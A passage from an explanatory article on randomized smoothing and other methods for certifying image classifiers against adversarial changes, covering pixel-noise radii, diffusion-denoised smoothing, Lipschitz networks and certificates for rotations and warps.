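A prediction without a radius takes much less computation, since the system only has to find the winning class. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, the system took 0.15 seconds per image, got 65% of ImageNet images right and gave no answer on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer on only 1%. An attacker can exploit the option to give no answer by making a change slightly shorter than R. This can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often gives no answer, even though the same class would still win the ideal vote.

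### A weak guarantee against small changes to every pixel

An L2 radius guarantees little in L-infinity terms when an image has many values. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a photograph by the same amount, an L2 radius of 1.16 allows a change of only 1.16/388 = 0.003 per value, about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. Certifying that radius with p_A = 0.99 would require noise with σ = 2.6, which is 2.6 times the range from black to white.

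Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels before classification halves the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the radius. However, the larger image has four times as many values, so changing every value by the same amount as before gives a change with twice the L2 length. The guarantee per value therefore stays the same.

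Other noise distributions can certify regions of other shapes. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise that certifies regions longer in some directions than in others. It also mentions research that proves limits on what smoothing can achieve.

### A denoiser in place of noise training

The base "network" in the theorem can be any program, including one that removes noise before it classifies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used this to certify an ordinary classifier without retraining it. They combined it with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. For each noisy copy, the program takes three steps:

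1. Find the stage of the diffusion process that matches the noise. At a stage with parameter α, the model expects √α times the image plus noise of variance 1 − α, so α must satisfy (1 − α)/α = σ².
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α and run the denoiser once to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the estimate with the ordinary classifier.

The diffusion model's pixel scale runs from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1, and the equation gives α = 0.5. Denoising in a single step gave more accurate classification than the usual gradual process, which adds a little new noise at every stage and so destroys information about the original picture.

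This method still depends on noise training, because the diffusion model was trained on noisy images. But one denoiser works for many noise levels and classifiers, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed a separate network for each σ. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its middle row shows the best result at each radius from the specially trained networks in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

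| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best special training by 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The denoiser gave much better results at small radii, and accuracy on clean images was 82.8% at the setting used for a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues state that they outperform all earlier methods up to a radius of 2, but their table shows slightly better earlier results at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0 the denoiser was ten points behind. Part of this gap may be due to the number of copies, since they used 10,000 on ImageNet, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence.

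The comparison does not isolate the denoiser's contribution, because the classifier had 305 million weights, the diffusion model had 552 million, and the system used extra training data. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%, compared with 43% for plain noise training in 2019. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

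### Results from 2025 and 2026

Denoising leaves errors that the classifier has not met before. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise)

in which both noises have unit variance. The error grows with σ, and in 3,000 CIFAR-10 images the distance between original and denoised versions grew accordingly. They therefore train the classifier on denoised images, but use an attack similar to PGD to choose noise that makes the classifier's loss high. The final system still votes over random noise, so the certificate stays valid. Hedayatnia and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

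Denoisers have not removed the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which adjusts the denoising process to each image, still describes smoothing as certifying predictions only against small attacks and reducing ordinary accuracy.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far larger gains for guarantees in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy is 85.0% at an L1 radius of 1 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 59.4% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in the paper's table. It is also nearly ten times as fast. But the method passes the noise through a straight-line approximation of the network. Ordinary smoothing's guarantee requires a true lower bound on p_A, which an approximation provides only if its error has a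 proven limit. Without such a limit, these figures are not comparable with certificates based on counted votes.

Another way to get a certificate uses no noise. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its score f(x), and that score can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance, then the decision stays the same within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. Multiplying the layers' values of K gives an upper bound for the whole network, but this bound can quickly become too large to be useful. Ten layers that each double distances would give a bound of 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using weight matrices that preserve distances exactly, so that K stays at 1.

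A certificate of this kind takes a single run of the network and has no 0.1% chance of being wrong. Such networks used to be small and inaccurate on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion weights and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to eight points over earlier networks of the same type. Smoothing still has the advantage of working with any existing classifier.

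### Certified resistance to rotations and warps

The vote also works when the random alteration is a rotation instead of pixel noise. The program rotates the image by many random angles from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and takes the majority class. If an attacker has already rotated the image by an angle a, a further rotation by β gives a total of a + β. The attack therefore only shifts the centre of the bell curve from 0 to a, and the same proof applies, with angles in place of distances:

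R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 10 degrees and p_A = 0.99, no rotation of less than 23 degrees can change the outcome of the vote. This guarantee is much more useful than the one for pixels, because an attacker who can only rotate the image has one direction to choose from, and the random rotations cover it fully. The base network needs training on random rotations for the same reason that it needs training on noise in the pixel version.

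The argument requires that two alterations in a row have the same effect as a single alteration of their combined strength. Shifts by whole pixels satisfy this exactly if the content that leaves one side of the image re-enters on the other. Rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives only approximately the same pixels as rotating it by 15, because each rotation blurs the image slightly through interpolation and cuts off the corners.

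Two papers deal with this error by combining rotations with pixel noise. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds the L2 size of the interpolation error and adds enough Gaussian noise for the pixel certificate to cover it. The bound is hard to obtain because the system receives only the rotated image, not the original. If the bound comes from a sample of typical images, the guarantee holds only with high probability for images of that type.

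*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) rotates the original image by many angles, computes a pixel certificate around each result, and proves that the image at every angle in between lies within one of the certified radii. The angles have to be very closely spaced. Suppose moving a 224-pixel photograph by one pixel changes it by an L2 distance of 5. With steps of 0.1 degrees, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a tested one. A rotation of 0.05 degrees moves the content at the edge by about a tenth of a pixel and changes the image by at most about 0.5. Covering 30 degrees in either direction then takes 601 certificates for one photograph.

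The first argument also applies to some kinds of blur. Away from the edges of the image, two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one Gaussian blur whose variance is the sum of their variances. Astigmatism and coma do not combine in this way, and neither do barrel and pincushion distortion, except approximately when they are weak. A certificate for these lens effects would have to cover the remaining error, as certificates for rotations do.

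Each certificate covers only the result of the vote, and only for the stated kind and range of alteration. It also depends on a particular method of interpolation and of filling the empty edges, which matters because networks adapt to such details. A rotation certificate does not cover an attacker who also changes pixels, unless the proof leaves a margin for that. It also does not cover a photograph from a different viewpoint, since moving the camera reveals and hides parts of the scene.

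The problem of many dimensions returns when an attacker can optimise a warp pixel by pixel. A warp of a 32 by 32 image has 2,048 displacements. With random displacements of σ = 0.5 pixels and p_A = 0.99, the formula would give a total length of 1.16 pixels, or about 0.026 pixels for each displacement. Even this small guarantee holds only if successive warps add up, which is not generally true. Smoothing can therefore certify resistance to sizeable shifts and rotations, which have only a few parameters, but it offers almost nothing against free-form warps.
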